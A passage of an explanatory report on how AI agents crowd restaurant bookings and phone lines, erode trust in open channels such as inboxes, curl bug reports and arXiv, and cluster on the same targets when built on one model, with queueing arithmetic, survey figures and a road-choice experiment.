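Some of this traffic is welcome. An agent may visit a shop because its user wants to buy something, and a shop that blocks it could lose the sale. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Osmonbekov that agents were almost "an entire new category, customer category" that no business would want to shut out. The device-identification company Fingerprint surveyed 300 US financial services leaders, and 40% said losing customers was their main fear about blocking genuine AI assistants by mistake.

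A shop can easily earn more from an agent's purchase than it spends serving the agent's requests. If a thousand expensive requests cost 10 cents to serve, a $2 profit on one sale covers 20,000 of them. But an agent that compares ten shops may buy from only one, and the other nine still have to serve its requests. People who compare prices by hand also cost shops money this way, but they usually give up sooner.

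Agents that fetch pages can also send visitors to websites. In the second quarter of 2026, ChatGPT-User made 6% fewer requests on DataDome's network, while people clicked through from ChatGPT to websites 17% more often. Meta's crawlers made 9.1 billion requests in the same quarter and sent almost no visitors. Wikimedia has nothing to sell to an agent and wants people to reuse its content, but it relies on some of its readers to become editors and donors. When an agent reads an article for someone who never visits the site, that person may get a good answer, but Wikimedia pays to serve the page and has no chance to recruit them.

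## How do booking agents crowd out other customers?

A restaurant table seats one party at a time and a phone line carries one call, so when an agent takes either, somebody else has to wait or go without. Restaurants in the United States and Britain began to complain about this in autumn 2026. Their complaints are specific, but nobody has published a count of how many bookings or calls come from agents. Most of the hard figures are for bots that resellers ran before ordinary people had agents.

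### What restaurants reported

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an agent that "books, buys and negotiates" (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, 2026). On 12 November, Meta extended it to phone calls, and Muse can now make reservations, schedule appointments and wait on hold (Bell, *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*, 2026). At first it called only US businesses, and only for subscribers paying at least $20 a month (Keverenge, *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*, 2026). Human contractors placed some of the early calls, according to internal posts described in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026), but a contractor's call ties up a restaurant's phone just as an AI system's does.

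The American complaints come mainly from the food site Grub Street, which is quoted at length in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts* (Barmann, 2026). Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of the Golden Steer in New York, told Grub Street that AI bookings were the most likely to be cancelled and to contain errors, such as a table for five booked for a party of two. Some customers then disputed the cancellation fee in emails that ran to several pages and read as if a lawyer had written them.

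Barmann also tried to book at Julius' Castle in San Francisco at noon on the day it released its tables. A month of reservations was gone in about 90 seconds, and Barmann found it hard to believe that people had booked them all by hand. Software may have made some of the bookings, but a few hundred keen diners who knew the release time could also have taken every table that fast.

Meta launched Muse in Britain on 24 November. Four days later, the Guardian reported that restaurants were getting automated booking enquiries by phone and online, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026). *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026), an article on an aggregator site, gives a second-hand account of one such call. Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, takes reservation calls every day from 11am. One caller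 sounded human but slightly off. When Strauss asked whether it was a bot, it answered, "Yes this is an AI booking process." Strauss told it never to call again.

It is doubtful that the caller was Muse. *UK Restaurants Push Back on AI Booking Bots After Meta's Muse Launch* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that nobody has confirmed it, and that Muse could still phone only American businesses less than two weeks before the British launch. Business Quarter also notes that the booking problems are not limited to one product and that no industry-wide figures exist.

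Faisal also reports that the booking platform Resy "has banned bots outright" after agents swarmed its restaurants, and that it closed several accounts that used bots to get into 4 Charles Prime Rib in New York. Resy was already acting against bots three years earlier, when a spokesperson told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that the company was deactivating offending accounts and blocking bot traffic. The ban is also narrower than "outright" suggests, because Resy objects to automation it has not approved but accepts AI booking through a channel it controls. It has announced that people can book its restaurants from inside ChatGPT.

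Some owners would rather go back to taking bookings by phone. Jeremy King, who owns three London restaurants, told diners they would get a prime table more easily by calling, and Strauss would drop online booking altogether if possible. But the bot that Strauss dealt with used the phone. A phone-only policy keeps out agents that can only use a browser, and it will become less effective as more agents become able to make calls.

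### Checking again and again

An agent watching for a free table may load the same page every minute, day and night. Suppose a table comes free at a random moment and two customers want it. One checks by hand once an hour, and the other has an agent that checks once a minute. On average, the first customer's next check comes 30 minutes after the table is free and the agent's comes after 30 seconds, so the agent gets the table 119 times out of 120.

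Now suppose ten customers want the table and all of them have such agents. Each has a one-in-ten chance, the same as if all ten had checked once an hour by hand, but the site has to serve 60 times as many page loads. Any customer who goes back to checking by hand while the others keep their agents will almost never get a table.

Repeated checking by bots is well documented. Resy reports that it blocked more than 830 million instances of bot traffic in the first quarter of 2025, or about 107 a second, well over a year before Muse existed. The number comes from a page that advertises Resy's security to restaurants. It shows how much automated traffic a booking site can receive, but not how much of that traffic comes from people who only want to book a meal for themselves.

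### Holding tables and cancelling late

A table that someone has booked and won't use is unavailable to everyone else until they cancel. The best data again come from Resy and concern resale. According to Kwok's article on Resy's website, *What Restaurant Operators Wish You Knew About Reservation Fraud*, bots and brokers failed to turn up four times as often as ordinary users between April and October 2024, and cancelled within 24 hours of the meal twice as often. The article does not give the rates for ordinary users.

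The law firm Holland & Knight (2025), writing about New York's law against unauthorised resale, attributes the no-shows to listing companies that booked in bulk and could not sell all the reservations. The damage fell on a small number of popular restaurants. Resy told Fox Business for *Restaurateur says 'fighting for our lives' against reservation scalping trend* that the problem affected under 2% of its restaurants, though severely, and one restaurateur had hired extra people to check bookings every day and cancel suspicious ones. Resy says that no-shows by bots and brokers fell by 90% in the year to mid-2025, and credits the New York law and its own detection software.

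Resellers fall outside the definition of a diffuse harm because they deliberately book tables they may never use. An ordinary user's agent isn't reselling tables, but it could still hold more than the user needs. Suppose six friends can't agree on where to eat, and one of them asks an agent to keep their options open. The agent books three restaurants for Friday and cancels two that afternoon. If a hundred groups do the same, they hold 300 tables but use only 100, and the other 200 become available after most people have already made plans. An indecisive person could do the same by phone, but would have to make three calls to book and two to cancel.

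OpenTable's terms of use allow a diner only one personal reservation per mealtime. The rule is hard to enforce across platforms, because a user can hold one table on OpenTable, another on Resy and a third by phone.

Late cancellation by ordinary users' AI agents is plausible, but the only direct report of it is Signorelli's remark, which reflects one owner's experience. OpenTable found that no-shows in UK restaurants fell by 6% in a year, according to Restaurant Online's *No-show rates fall year-on-year, report finds* (2026). This suggests that AI tools had not caused a general rise in empty tables by October, when the finding came out. However, Muse had not yet reached Britain, and a diner who cancels an hour ahead does not count as a no-show.

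### Tying up the phone

Google was making automated calls to businesses well before Muse. In July 2025 it began letting people in the US ask an AI agent to call local businesses about prices and available appointments. One request can set off calls to several hair salons, plumbers, vets or garages.

The only published figures on how those calls went come from Invoca, which sells software for tracking and handling phone calls and advises businesses to prepare for more of them. In a press release, Invoca (2025) reported that businesses left 26% of Google's pricing calls unanswered and gave no price on 48% of the calls they did answer. About 38% of calls therefore produced a price, so an agent had to call between two and three businesses, on average, to get one. Many of the failures were nobody's fault, since plumbers and pest controllers often explained that they could not quote without visiting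 the home. A local caller might have guessed this.

Monthly calls more than doubled in October 2025 and roughly quadrupled in November, but they still made up less than 1% of calls to the businesses that the feature covered. The figures are a year old and cover only Google's service. They are good evidence that agents' calls take up staff time and often achieve nothing, but Invoca did not measure whether any other customer had to wait.

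A business can opt out of further automated calls from Google by saying so during a call, according to Google's *Help protect against fraudulent calls*. The caller announces that it is from Google and why it is calling. The business still has to answer at least once, and opting out does not stop calls from anyone else.

Whether the calls harm other customers depends on how busy the line already is. If one person answers a booking line and calls last a minute on average, the line can handle 60 calls an hour. Customers ring at random times and stay on the line until someone answers. In the standard model of such a queue, if λ calls arrive per hour, the average caller spends 1/(60 − λ) hours on the phone, including the conversation. That is 6 minutes at 50 calls an hour and 20 minutes at 57.

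The formula also gives the delay that one more call causes everybody else. A small rise in λ lengthens the average time at a rate of 1/(60 − λ)². That increase applies to all λ people who ring each hour, so an extra call adds λ/(60 − λ)² hours to their combined time.

| Calls per hour | Average time on the phone | Time one extra call costs other callers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 minutes | 45 seconds |
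| 50 | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 55 | 12 minutes | 2 hours 12 minutes |
| 57 | 20 minutes | 6 hours 20 minutes |

These are the effects of a single extra call. If one extra call arrives every hour, the line goes from 57 calls an hour to 58, and the average time rises from 20 minutes to 30. For every hour the line stays that busy, the original 57 callers lose an average of ten minutes each, or nine and a half hours in total.

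Even a share as small as the one Invoca found could matter on such a line. If agents make 1% of the 57 calls, removing those calls would cut the average time from 20 minutes to about 17. On a line that takes 20 calls an hour, removing 1% of calls would save each caller about half a second.

Longer calls delay other customers just as extra calls do. If staff have to work out whether they are talking to a machine, and the average call grows from 60 seconds to 62, the line can handle only about 58 calls an hour. With 57 calls still arriving each hour, the average caller's total time on the phone, including the wait, rises from 20 minutes to about 56.

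The model overstates the wait on most real lines, because people hang up and the dinner rush ends before the queue reaches its long-run average. But hanging up also keeps a busy line usable. A person who hears that the wait is 20 minutes may try again later, which shortens the wait for everyone behind them. An agent that can wait on hold has no such reason to give up, because its user can do something else in the meantime. So agents may keep calling when people would stop, though nobody has yet published data showing this.

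Kowalski notes that, according to Meta's help page, each subscriber can make up to 20 Muse calls a day. This limit doesn't protect any particular restaurant. If fifty subscribers each called the same small restaurant once on a Friday evening, they would all be far below the limit but could still fill its line for most of an hour.

### Who loses?

Booking agents most obviously harm people who don't have one. These people find out about a free table after it has gone, and when they ring instead, they spend their own time on hold behind automated callers, which lose nothing by waiting. A return to telephone booking helps people who are free to ring at 11am, but makes things worse for anyone who is at work then or finds it hard to use a phone.

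Booking agents probably hurt small businesses more than large ones. Faisal reports that Meta has arranged direct connections for Muse with several big British companies, including Marks & Spencer and easyJet, and that the agent uses the ordinary websites of companies without one. A chain can also have a call centre handle the extra calls. At Bouchon Racine, a co-owner answers the phone, so every minute spent talking to a bot is taken from customers and cooking. OpenTable's partnership with Muse may spare the restaurants on its platform some of this, if Muse books through OpenTable instead of phoning them.

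People who use agents can lose out too. The first few people to have an agent check for tables every minute gain a large advantage, but it disappears once everyone else competing for the same tables does the same. They may then be paying $20 a month for the chance they used to have for free. They also suffer from mistakes such as Signorelli's table for five, and from any rule a restaurant adopts to keep bots out. BNN Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the New York bar Double Chicken Please cut the number of seats it offered for reservation and let in more walk-ins after bots took many of its tables. This change is fair to people who can queue at the door but less useful to those travelling from another city, whether or not they use an agent.

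Nearly all the restaurants named in the complaints have more would-be diners than tables. When a restaurant is full every night, an agent can only change who eats there, so any table it books for its user is unavailable to another customer. When a restaurant has empty tables, an agent's booking displaces no one and may bring in money the owner would not otherwise have had. The complaints are therefore weak evidence about the typical restaurant, which may benefit from the extra bookings.

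### The case for booking agents

An agent can phone a restaurant or a public office for people who can't easily do so themselves, for example because they are deaf, have a speech impairment or don't speak the local language. Loosemore (2026), in *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, suggests that British services may have to accept such calls as a "reasonable adjustment", the term in equality law for a change that lets a disabled person use a service. Loosemore also fears that people with no such need will abuse the argument. But an organisation that hangs up on every AI caller will sometimes turn away a person who has no other way of phoning.

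Agents also make it cheaper to get ahead of other diners. Celebrities pay Kimberley Coke, a concierge quoted by Faisal, to secure tables at sought-after restaurants by phone and WhatsApp. Coke called the swarm of bots "terrifying". The bots compete with Coke's business, which also gets its clients tables that other diners wanted. OpenTable exempts concierges from its one-table rule. If it is acceptable to pay a person to get ahead of other diners, it is hard to see why it would be wrong to use a $20 subscription for the same purpose. The main difference is volume, since only a few people could ever afford a concierge.

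Booking agents could also fill tables that would otherwise stay empty. If a party of four cancels a 7pm booking at 5pm, someone who checks once a day will miss the opening, while an agent checking every minute could book it in time. The constant checking that shuts out people without agents could therefore also reduce restaurants' losses from late cancellations. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. A waiting list can fill these tables with much less traffic, and Kwok describes one that Resy already runs, which alerts diners when a table becomes available.

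Booking platforms have evidence that agents are good for business. OpenTable says its connections with AI models seated 17 times more diners than a year earlier, and that people who came through AI tools spent 20% more, according to PYMNTS's *OpenTable Reports Diners Reached Through AI Tools Spend 20% More* (2026). The number of diners a year earlier may have been small, and some of the new ones would have booked anyway. They also came through channels that OpenTable runs, so restaurants can't use the figures to predict the effects of agents that book without permission.

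Demand for booking agents is likely to grow. In a survey of more than 5,000 British consumers, 19% used AI tools to plan visits to pubs, bars and restaurants, and another 50% said they would consider it (Gover, 2026, *Almost one in five consumers use AI*). These figures are for planning visits rather than booking them, but agents such as Muse now offer to do both.

### Clinics, visas and public offices

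The same crowding would do far more harm to people trying to reach a clinic or get a visa appointment than to diners, who can eat somewhere else if they miss a table. Patients and visa applicants may have no alternative. Restaurants can also charge for bookings to discourage people from holding spare ones, but a charge is harder to justify for a doctor's appointment.

The evidence on these appointments is thin. Loosemore expects agents to "vastly increase demand" on telephone lines, including those of public services, but gives no call counts. Stein's warning about government websites and emergency lines was also about what could happen. The closest thing to a measurement comes from Invoca's study. Among the businesses it covered, vets had the largest rise in pricing calls from Google in November 2025, over 1,700% on average. They answered only 65% of those calls, the lowest share of any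 group listed. These figures are consistent with busy reception desks, but they don't show that any pet owner failed to get through.

On 16 November, Loosemore thought that people who run services probably had "a few years" before agents such as Muse became mainstream. Muse became available in Britain eight days later, but most patients are still far from having an agent ring the surgery at 8am.

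## How does machine contact wear down trust?

Inboxes, submissions pages and bug-report forms are open channels, meaning that strangers can use them without an introduction. They work only while recipients expect enough of the messages to be worth reading. Each message from a stranger raises or lowers that expectation a little, so whether a new sender gets read depends partly on what earlier senders sent.

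### When a reader should give up

Suppose that reading a message takes a minute and that a good message is worth 20 minutes to its reader. If 100 messages arrive in a week and 10 are good, reading them all takes 100 minutes and yields 200 minutes of value, a net gain of 100. Now suppose the number of worthless messages triples from 90 to 270 while the number of good ones stays at 10.

| Worthless messages | Share that are good | Expected value of opening one | Net value of reading them all |
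|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10% | 2 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 190 | 5% | 1 minute | 0 |
| 270 | 3.6% | 0.7 minutes | −80 minutes |

When 270 worthless messages arrive with 10 good ones, the average message isn't worth opening. A sensible reader stops opening them, so the good ones go unread too.

At 190 worthless messages, the reader's gain from reading has shrunk to zero, so the reader loses nothing by giving up. The ten people who wrote something useful do lose, but the reader has little reason to consider their loss.

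Real readers can often delete a message after glancing at the subject line, so they can cope with more junk than this. But they also have to guess the share of good messages from the ones they have opened, and a reader who has stopped opening them gets no new evidence. If the worthless messages fell back to 90 and the reader opened ten messages to check, about one time in three all ten would be worthless and the reader would wrongly conclude that nothing had improved.

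### Lemons and costly signals

Good senders may also leave. "The Market for 'Lemons'", a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof, describes this process in the used car market. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one (a lemon) offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of good cars withdraw because that price is too low, which lowers the average quality and then the price. In the worst case nobody trades, even though many buyers and sellers would have gained.

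In the inbox example, reading is still worthwhile with 150 worthless messages, because opening a message is worth 1.25 minutes. But a reader with that much junk may answer fewer strangers, and four of the ten good senders may decide a careful letter is no longer worth writing. That leaves 6 good messages out of 156, and the value of opening a message drops to 0.77 minutes. The reader then stops reading well before the junk reaches 190 messages.

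Careful senders used to be able to set themselves apart by making an effort. In 1973 another economist, Michael Spence, explained that a signal is informative if it is hard to send, but less hard for people who have the quality in question. A signal can also be informative if it is worth more to sincere people. A festival organiser who really wants one professor might spend half an hour on a letter about that professor's work. Someone trying fifty professors in the hope that one accepts would need 25 hours to do the same, so would probably send a form letter. The professor can tell the two apart without knowing either sender. Once an agent can write fifty tailored letters in a few minutes, the tailoring no longer shows which sender is serious.

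The best evidence that machine contact has worn down trust comes from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the site's coding jobs, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Before chatbots spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored to the job helped a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26. Afterwards, tailoring helped much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

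In April 2023, a freelance job site gave some paying members a button that wrote cover letters for them. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed 5.8 million bids from before and after the launch. The correlation between a tailored letter and a callback from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't see who had used it. People who still wrote their own letters got less for their effort, although they had not caused the change. This measured loss of trust shows up in how employers treated applicants, not only in how they felt about AI.

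Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages, but employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. That favours established workers over newcomers. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, but the total gain to workers and employers fell by only 1%. On these figures, most of the harm comes from changes in who gets hired. Both studies concern people who used AI to write, not agents that found jobs and applied by themselves.

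### Channels that have narrowed

curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its maintainers used to pay people who reported security flaws. In most years more than 15% of the reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. In a May 2025 post that Willison quotes, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, threatened to ban anyone who sent AI "slop" and wrote that the project had yet to see one valid report made with AI help. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards.

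The reports then improved, and by April the share of real vulnerabilities was back to 15% or 16%, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that junk reports were "practically gone". All of the hundreds received in the previous few months had involved AI to some extent, and most were accurate.

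curl restricted its channels further all the same. Since 26 October it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where more volunteers can help, and has kept its private channel for serious ones. Stenberg attributed the change entirely to an "avalanche" of reports in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). About ten a day were arriving at the time, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for October 24, 2026. The project also cut the number of code changes that one contributor can have open at once to two, whether or not the contributor uses AI.

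Curl's maintainers lost trust in 2025 but were mainly overloaded in late 2026. Better AI tools can restore trust while making the overload worse. In the inbox example, suppose that 10% of messages are good again but 1,000 now arrive each week. Reading them all would be worthwhile, but it would take nearly 17 hours. A reader with 100 minutes to spare opens 100 messages and finds 10 good ones, the same number as before the volume rose. The other 90 good messages go unread and unanswered.

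arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers before peer review, has both problems. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, so the number took eight years to double. It nearly doubled again in only two more years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and those submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and that volunteer moderators had to restrain only the few people well above it. Since 1 October, arXiv has accepted no more than two submissions a month from each person.

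Some of the growth probably comes from real research that AI has made faster. But arXiv also reports a marked increase in dense, AI-written papers of little value. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors take up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time. As a result, good papers by other people can wait days or weeks. Avasthi (2026) objects that under the cap, the volunteers' time determines how much research arXiv publishes, rather than the amount of science being done. Rejected submissions also count towards the cap, so an honest and productive researcher can run out of chances to submit.

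The science and technology journal The New Atlantis received fewer than 10 unsolicited submissions a month before ChatGPT and 83 in July 2026, according to Entangled Text's *The New Atlantis bans all AI-written text* (2026). It now presumes that any text that reads like AI is AI-written unless the writer can prove otherwise. This shows a loss of trust more clearly than a cap does, because a stranger whose style happens to resemble a chatbot's starts out under suspicion. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has temporarily stopped accepting error reports for his books because readers with AI can produce them faster than he can check them, Newsroom America reported in November 2026. His pause is a response to overload, but it also stops careful readers from reporting mistakes.

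The senders in all these cases seem to have been mostly people using AI. Stenberg suspects that some contributors to curl don't understand the changes their agents made, but a person still decided to contribute. When an agent also chooses whom to contact, people have one less reason to limit how much they send. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for press inboxes, although journalists were among those who complained about iLands.

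### How readers react to suspected AI

Rob Pike's anger at AI Village is weak evidence of lost trust, because someone can find one email infuriating and still open the next one from a stranger. Experiments can test trust more directly by changing what readers know about who wrote a text.

Most of these studies find that readers trust a text less when told that AI helped write it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosure reduced trust even among people who already suspected AI. It also describes a "Replicant Effect", in which trust falls when readers believe that some of the texts in front of them come from AI and some do not, as is the case in most inboxes today. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) cites a study of email in which readers trusted writers less after learning that AI had been involved, though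 what people said about AI did not always match how they reacted.

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) comes closest to testing Spence's idea. Participants imagined receiving an apology or a message blaming them, with or without an AI label, and estimated how likely a warm or a cold person would be to send it. They thought the message revealed less about the sender's character when it had the label. An apology written with AI help may be just as polite, but the reader learns less from it about whether the sender is sorry.

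Professionals report a similar penalty. In a survey of code reviewers, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that 64.9% initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, 24.3% trusted both equally, and 10.9% trusted AI-written changes more. Reviewers who had seen more AI-written changes were only slightly less wary. These are stated attitudes, so they may exaggerate the difference in how reviewers treat the code.

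When readers don't know that AI helped write a text, the trust penalty can disappear or even reverse. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) gave 802 British readers 20p for each of four political paragraphs and let them pass any part of it to the paragraph's author. The author would receive triple what the reader passed on and could return some of it. Readers passed on an average of 1.56p more when AI had helped write the paragraph. The difference was 2.49p for paragraphs in which AI had most changed the impression the author made. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found in a preregistered experiment that AI alteration had no effect on trust. Participants could barely tell which posts AI had altered, and when unsure they assumed that a person had written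 them.

Together, the results give each sender a reason to hide the use of AI. Someone who admits it will probably lose some trust, while someone who conceals it may gain a little. If most people conceal it, readers who learn that AI writing is common can only become more suspicious of everyone. Agents that say they are AI, as those at AI Village and iLands did, face a loss of trust that a dishonest agent would avoid.

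These experiments measure reactions to a few texts in one sitting, so they don't show whether a person who receives forty agent emails in a week stops answering strangers. The Röttger result also concerns political opinions, not requests for the reader's time. Employers' behaviour on Freelancer.com is better evidence of what happens as trust wears down, even though the employers had invited the applications.

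### Can filters and new norms restore trust?

Filters could largely solve this problem, as they did when bulk spam threatened to make email useless. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the 270 worthless messages and mistakenly blocks one of the 10 good ones. Reading the remaining 27 worthless messages and 9 good ones gains the reader 144 minutes, more than before the flood. Even a filter that removed only 40% of the worthless messages and made the same mistake would make reading barely worthwhile again.

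However, agents' messages are harder to filter than bulk spam. Spam filters can look for the same text in thousands of inboxes or for senders with a bad record, but an agent can write a different, relevant email to each person from an ordinary account. If the filter caught only 30% of the junk, the reader would still do better to give up reading.

A filter that looked for AI writing would also reject many of the accurate reports that curl needs, because AI wrote them. Mistakes can harm the people being screened, too. In a 2025 post that Willison quotes, Kyle Kingsbury described having no time to screen out AI-written applications to an online community, knowing that a wrong decision "costs a real human being their connection" to it.

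New norms can make messages quicker to read. Curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks people to explain problems briefly in their "own human voice" and to spend a few extra minutes making the message easy to understand. The programmer Armin Ronacher, whom Willison also quotes, wants bug reports to contain only what the person did, what they expected, what happened and the exact error. If such rules halved the reading time in the example to 30 seconds per message, reading all 280 messages would take 140 minutes and bring in 200 minutes' worth of benefit, so the channel would be worth keeping open even if the amount of junk stayed the same.

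But an agent can write briefly and sound human, so these norms depend partly on the sender's honesty. Curl asked people to declare their use of AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. Quality later recovered. Stenberg credits better AI tools rather than anything curl did, but curl had stopped paying cash rewards a few weeks earlier, which probably helped.

Judging senders by their record or their contacts is harder to get around, but it makes a channel less open. Since January 2026, new arXiv authors have needed an endorsement from an established author. Before that, an academic email address was enough. A good researcher who doesn't know anyone on arXiv now has to find an endorser before a moderator will look at the paper.

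## Why do agents built on the same model crowd the same targets?

Even a modest number of messages or calls can overwhelm a target if most of them go to it. Suppose 1,000 people each ask an agent to phone a clinic at opening time. There are 100 suitable clinics, each with one phone line, and a call lasts three minutes.

| How the agents choose | Calls per chosen clinic | Average wait | Total waiting |
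|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 100 clinics | 10 | 13.5 minutes | 225 hours |
| Evenly over the same five clinics | 200 | about 5 hours | 4,975 hours |

Both rows have the same number of calls, but callers in the second wait 22 times as long, and 95 clinics get no calls. Calls would spread out fairly evenly without any planning. If every agent picked a clinic at random, the busiest would typically get 18 or 19 calls. Severe crowding happens only when something leads the agents to choose the same clinics.

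Copies of one model that receive similar requests tend to pick the same recipient, website, hour or route, even if they never communicate. This may help explain why one scholar received roughly 40 emails from iLands agents in about a week.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of agents can fail. Agents miscoordinate when they have the same goal but fail to cooperate, conflict when they have different goals and fail to cooperate, and collude when they cooperate but should compete. One of the seven risk factors the report lists for such failures, network effects, includes failures that happen together because the agents are alike. On these definitions, the clinic callers are in conflict because each wants an appointment for its own principal, even though all would gain by spreading out. An agent can therefore add to the crowding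 while serving its principal faithfully.

### How often do copies choose alike?

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people and 16 language models to name any city, any colour and ten other kinds of thing. Some had no reason to match or differ, some would earn a reward for matching an unseen partner's answer, and others would earn one for giving a different answer. The agreement rate is the chance that two separate answers match.

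| Task | People | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name anything | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

If two agents choose the same target with probability A, each agent in a group of 1,000 shares its target with 999 × A others on average. That is about 579 others for copies of a model, which match 58% of the time, and about 140 at the human rate of 14%. When trying to differ, each copy would still share its target with about 270 others, compared with 40 for people.

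The models had many answers to choose from, and their written reasoning usually included the right idea of picking something obscure. But copies of the same model often picked the same obscure answer. Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy lowered agreement by only two percentage points.

Ballestero and colleagues collected these answers in November 2025, and some newer models do better. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing one-off games against copies of themselves. Several small open-weight models did well when the game rewarded matching choices, but came close to the worst possible score when it rewarded different ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well at both. However, these games had only two players. Most of the open-weight models did worse in larger team games, and the researchers didn't test the Gemini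 and GPT models in those because of the cost.

### A warning that filled one road

Ezaki and colleagues tested a larger group in August and September 2026. Fifty agents, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, chose between two identical roads every morning. A road carrying n of the N drivers took 20 + 80 × n/N minutes, so everyone's journey took 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 if they all chose the same road. Each agent saw its own last five journeys and, in most versions of the experiment, a traffic message. The researchers ran each version ten times, for 60 days each time.

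| Morning message | Average journey | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Nearly everyone changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 71 minutes | Smaller swings |
| Which road was less crowded | 64 minutes | Close to an even split |
| The same tip plus a warning | 95 minutes | About 96% stayed on one road |

A one-sentence warning told agents that many drivers would probably see the same tip and switch, so the quieter road might become congested. Each agent concluded that the others would switch, so it stayed put. The quieter road remained nearly empty, and the next morning every agent got the same message again. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. Hardly any did, and none of the ten groups had escaped the pattern when the researchers extended the runs to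 100 days. Drivers who tossed a coin each morning would have averaged 61 minutes, less than the agents averaged under any of the four messages.

The economist W. Brian Arthur described the underlying problem in 1994, using the example of the El Farol bar in Santa Fe. *Shedding light on El Farol* (Challet, Marsili and Ottino, 2004) analyses a version in which 100 customers decide independently whether to go to a bar with 60 seats. If they all expect a crowd, nobody goes, and if they all expect an empty bar, everyone goes. A forecast that everybody believes and acts on therefore turns out wrong. According to *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, Arthur's point is that the situation forces people's expectations to diverge. Copies of one model are less likely to diverge because they tend to form the same expectation from the same information.

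The crowding depended on how many agents got the warning as well as on its wording. When Ezaki and colleagues gave it to only five of 20 agents and showed the other 15 the previous day's travel times, the average journey was 65 minutes, compared with 71 when nobody got the warning and 95 when everyone did. The five warned agents avoided the quiet road while most of the others headed for it, so the two groups partly balanced each other.

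Other models reacted less strongly to the warning. It added about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither settled on one road. GPT-5.4 mini also avoided the worst pattern when it reasoned before answering, with averages of 70 to 75 minutes. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning and averaged 92 minutes. Every agent's prompt included an instruction to consider how other drivers might react, which may have contributed to all these results.

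### Who bore the cost?

People did much better in the same game. Twelve groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes, whether they saw yesterday's times or the tip with the warning. Some regularly took the recommended road and others regularly avoided it, which probably helped keep the roads balanced.

Ezaki and colleagues then put people and agents in the same groups of 20, eight groups for each mix, and gave everyone the warning.

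| Agents | People | Average for agents | Average for people | Average for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 10 | 67 minutes | 57 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 15 | 5 | 80 minutes | 44 minutes | 71 minutes |

With 15 agents on one road, the most five people can do is all take the other. The formula then gives 80 minutes for the agents and 40 for the people, which is close to what happened. The people seem to have learned this from experience. They knew some players were AI, but not how many. On average they guessed 63%, when the true figure was 25%.

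The agents lost here because they were predictable, whereas in the restaurant examples people without agents lost out because agents were faster. If these agents had been driving real commuters, their users would have spent nearly twice as long on the road as everyone else. This difference isn't visible in the group average of 71 minutes.

The researchers registered their plans for the human studies in advance, including a test of the prediction that roads would become less balanced as the share of agents rose. Imbalance rose in all eight sets of groups, which has a probability of 1 in 256 if the sets were independent and each was equally likely to go either way. But some sets shared recruitment sessions, and treating linked sets as single units raises the probability to 1 in 16 or 1 in 4, depending on how strictly one links them. The researchers also authorised some of the last groups after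 seeing earlier results. The figures of 80 and 44 minutes come from a descriptive comparison, not the registered test, though the arithmetic of the roads makes such a gap unavoidable once 15 agents move together. For the all-agent runs, the researchers fixed their main hypotheses in the code beforehand but did not register them publicly.

### Do stronger models crowd less?

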